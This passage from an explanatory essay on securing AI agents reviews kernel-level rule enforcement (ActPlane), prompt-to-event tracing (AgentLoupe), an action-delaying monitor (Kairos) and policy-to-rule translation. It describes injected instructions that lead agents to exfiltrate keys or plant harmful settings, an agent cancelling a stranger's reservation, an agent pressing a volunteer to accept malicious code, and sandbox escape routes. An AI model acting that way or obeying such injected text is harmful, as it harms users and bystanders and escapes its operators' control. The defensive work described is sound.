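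*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a similar system. An agent writes rules in a simple language, and software compiles them into kernel checks. One rule blocks an agent from committing code until the project's tests have passed, even if the commit is inside a script. On the researchers' own benchmark, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives, and it slowed agents' work by 1.9 percent. In 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74 percent of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it.

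ActPlane separates the rules an agent writes for itself from those loaded before the agent starts, which the agent can't weaken. This matters because a deceived agent may write itself useless rules. Even the protected rules depend on how they describe the action. For example, a ban on running the program called git doesn't cover another program that does the same job.

### Tracing a kernel event back to a prompt

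*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works in the other direction. It responds to a weakness in AgentSight, which links a model's replies to later events partly by following the processes the agent starts. Suppose an agent writes a harmful script and schedules it to run every hour. The computer's scheduler starts the script, perhaps long after the agent has exited, so following the agent's processes doesn't lead to it.

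AgentLoupe attaches a label to the things the agent touches:

1. Like AgentSight, it reads the agent's conversation with its model through the encryption library, and it gives each new prompt a number.
2. The process that sent the prompt gets that number as a label, and any process it starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label too.
4. A process that later opens or runs the file picks up the label, whoever started that process.
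5. Network connections also pass labels on, and each recorded event includes its label.

An investigator can then group the events by label and find the prompt they came from. These labels resemble those in information-flow control, but AgentLoupe uses them only to keep a record and doesn't block anything.

To limit label explosion, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a fresh label and notes its link to the old one.

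Bao and colleagues tried this on two attacks. In the scheduled-script attack, AgentLoupe traced the later network connection back to the prompt that had produced the script. In the other, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a project's settings file, and a separate session later followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. Across three programming tasks with Claude Code, averaged over five runs each, AgentLoupe increased completion time by 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

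Two case studies show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels reach unrelated events or miss related ones, and they name both as open problems. AgentLoupe also has to be attached to the encryption code that a particular agent uses. It might help the shop identify the email behind a wrong refund, but only after the shop had paid it.

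Some broader evidence supports combining layers. Liu, Coskun and Ding (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected 4,047 agent sessions with records from both the kernel and the application. Across four types of detector, using both records generally worked better than using either alone. These results concern detection, so a company would still need a way to act on them in time.

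### Controls that work whatever the cause

Some controls work regardless of why an action is happening. Many industrial plants have a safety shutdown system separate from the system running the machinery. It has its own sensors and a simple rule, such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit. It closes the valve whether the cause is an attacker, a typing error or a worn part.

The waterworks that took its dosing schedule from a boxed AI could install a separate sensor to measure the chemical in the treated water and stop the pump if the concentration exceeds a fixed limit. The engineer could still enter a dangerous schedule, but the pump wouldn't run on it for long.

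The shutdown needs its own sensor because an attacker may control the readings on the ordinary one, as happened at Natanz. Nobody should be able to change the shutdown's limit from the computer that runs the pump. The shutdown must also leave the system in a safe state, and stopping the pump may not do that, since untreated water can be dangerous too. The waterworks might have to close the outlet and supply customers from a reservoir. A shutdown also can't prevent harms that don't affect anything it measures, such as a leaked document.

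Delaying an action is useful when later events will show whether it is harmful. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that can delay an agent's action as well as allow or refuse it. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a software project follows a guide that tells it to install a script, which will run whenever someone commits code. Many honest guides give the same instruction, so the monitor has no good reason yet to allow or refuse the script.

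Kairos puts the script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent keep working. When the agent commits its code, the script runs and tries to send the user's secret key to an outsider. The policy blocks the transfer, and a reviewer, a language model or a person, then discards the script, which was never in the real project.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. Agents completed 85.1 percent of harmless tasks with it and 82.7 percent without it. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse every action it would have held for review, the attack success rate barely changed, but task completion fell to 42.7 percent. In this test, the policy provided the security, and holding actions for review kept the agent useful.

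Results were worse in harder settings. Attacks that adapted to Kairos succeeded 8.8 percent of the time, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1 percent of tasks with Kairos and 55.5 percent without it, because later steps often needed something the monitor was holding. Hempel and colleagues note that none of the benchmarks includes an attack made up of steps that are each legitimate.

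Holding an action works only while it can wait. Kairos can keep a file change in a copy, and it can delay a message if the agent doesn't need the reply. But an agent that requests a web page needs the page to continue, so Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

If an action is reversible, people can check it afterwards instead of beforehand. If the gym's software had kept a cancelled place free for an hour, someone could have restored the stranger's position. Each hold would have made the next person on the waitlist wait an extra hour. The shop could similarly hold refunds to new customers for a day. This approach doesn't work for disclosures, because they can't be reversed.

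A second approval can stop an action that can't be undone. It has to be outside the agent's reach, with a separate login and a screen that gets its details directly from the payment system. At three minutes each, approving all of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds would take 50 hours. Approving only the 30 exceptions would take an hour and a half, and the person doing it would be more likely to stay attentive.

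### Translating a written policy into rules

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, and automatic translation into enforceable rules is still unreliable. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested such translation on 372 access rules. A language model given a single prompt produced a correct policy 15.3 percent of the time. The rate was 50.3 percent with a longer process that split each rule into parts, such as the person, action and condition, and then tested the result.

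Some of the errors would be hard to notice. The simple method left out the ownership condition, which the gym's software lacked for cancellations, in 60 percent of the policies that needed one. It also turned bans into code that banned nothing, and gave permissions meant for one nurse to all nurses. The longer process kept every ownership condition and handled 87.5 percent of the bans correctly. Its measure of correctness is a set of automatic tests, so a policy could pass them and still differ from what its author meant.

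Checking only the form of a policy catches few such mistakes. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that five structural tests found 9.2 percent of the errors researchers had deliberately put into correct policies. The tests could detect a duplicate rule, but not a rule about the wrong person. The paper's method instead compares each extracted rule with the sentence it came from. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses automatic checks for syntax, undefined terms and contradictions, and repeats the translation until the policy improves. These checks are useful, but a policy that lets the agent refund any order to any card could pass all of them.

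The text of a policy often doesn't contain enough information to translate it into a rule. For ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. They found 1,127 policies about things a computer system could observe, but only 26.4 percent of these could be translated into rules from the text alone. Another 64.2 percent needed knowledge of the project, such as which command "run the full test suite" refers to, and the remaining 9.4 percent depended on the current task.

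*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires a written policy and its formal translation to agree on every decision in every situation the system can reach. Someone would first have to define words such as "sensitive" for that system. The paper describes this as an open research problem.

The shop's written policy can tell the agent to be generous to loyal customers and alert to abuse, and the agent can interpret that as well as it can. The payment system needs only the few terms that have an exact meaning: the order, the amount, the destination and the daily total. If the agent misjudges who counts as loyal, the shop loses some money or annoys a customer, but the payment system still enforces the caps. A person should write the payment system's few rules and test them with refunds that should pass and refunds that should fail.

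This works less well when the harm depends on what a message means. A rule against revealing sensitive information has no equivalent of a $5,000 cap. The company can limit who receives messages, but a person or a model will still have to decide whether a particular paragraph is sensitive.

### Harm on other people's systems

Andrew couldn't repair the gym's software, and many companies' agents similarly work mostly through services that someone else runs. The service's owner is in the best position to add a check, and a check there protects against every agent and human customer. DNA synthesis companies do this when they screen orders, regardless of which software produced the design. But an owner who doesn't bear the loss may have little reason to pay for a check.

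The person running the agent can sometimes build a substitute. A small program between Andrew's agent and the gym could have held the gym password, kept a list of the reservations it had made for Andrew, and passed on cancellations only for those. It wouldn't have needed a record of who owned the other reservations. The program would have blocked the cancellation of the stranger's reservation, but also of any class Andrew had booked on his phone and not added to the list. It would have protected the gym's customers only from this agent.

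A substitute like this depends on a record on the agent's side that separates proper requests from improper ones. The AI Security Institute had no such record when an agent in its test pressed a stranger to accept malicious code. The agent's operators couldn't easily have written a rule about which messages would mislead a volunteer on a public website.

### Harms that nobody listed

The procedure starts by naming a harmful change, but nobody can name every harmful change. Before the incident, Andrew probably would not have thought that an agent might remove strangers from a waitlist.

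One answer is to list the permitted effects instead of the forbidden ones. The program that passes on only Andrew's own cancellations would also have blocked changes to a stranger's membership or payment card, even if he had never thought of them. Either list will always be incomplete, but people notice and complain when a missing permission blocks useful work, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

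Limits on quantity can also reduce the damage from many different mistakes, including some that nobody anticipated. One example is a cap on how many records an agent may change in an hour. Such a cap would not have helped the gym's customer, who lost a place because of a single request.

Companies can add restrictions as they learn. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that if the meaning of the rules stays fixed and the software enforces them correctly, narrowing the set of permitted actions can't allow an action that an earlier rule blocked. Retraining a model, by contrast, may fix one fault and introduce another. But somebody has to suffer the harm, or come close to it, before the company adds the restriction.

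### When broad isolation is better

A separate check for every harm can also take more work than it's worth. Suppose a company wants an agent to summarise contracts stored on its own server. It could put recipient checks on email, chat, file sharing and every other service the agent might use to leak a contract. Or it could cut off all network access except to the model, which takes less work and also prevents leaks through services nobody thought of. The agent can still summarise the contracts because it doesn't need those services.

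The choice becomes harder when the task needs some outside access. A refund agent has to reach the payment system, so isolating it completely would mean handling refunds by hand. That may still be right for a shop with five refunds a day, because an employee can process them in 15 minutes, while giving an agent access would require the shop to build and test several controls.

Broad isolation is also the better choice when the possible harms are too varied to list and too serious to risk. Tests of a model's hacking ability are an example, since they are meant to show what the model can do, and the people it might harm have no part in them. The AI Security Institute accepted some loss of realism when it stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. Isolation also makes sense temporarily, while a company investigates an incident or waits for a supplier to add a missing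 check.

Even then, the company has to list the routes out. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package service that did. The contract agent's connection to its model is another route, and so is the summary, which somebody will read and may act on.
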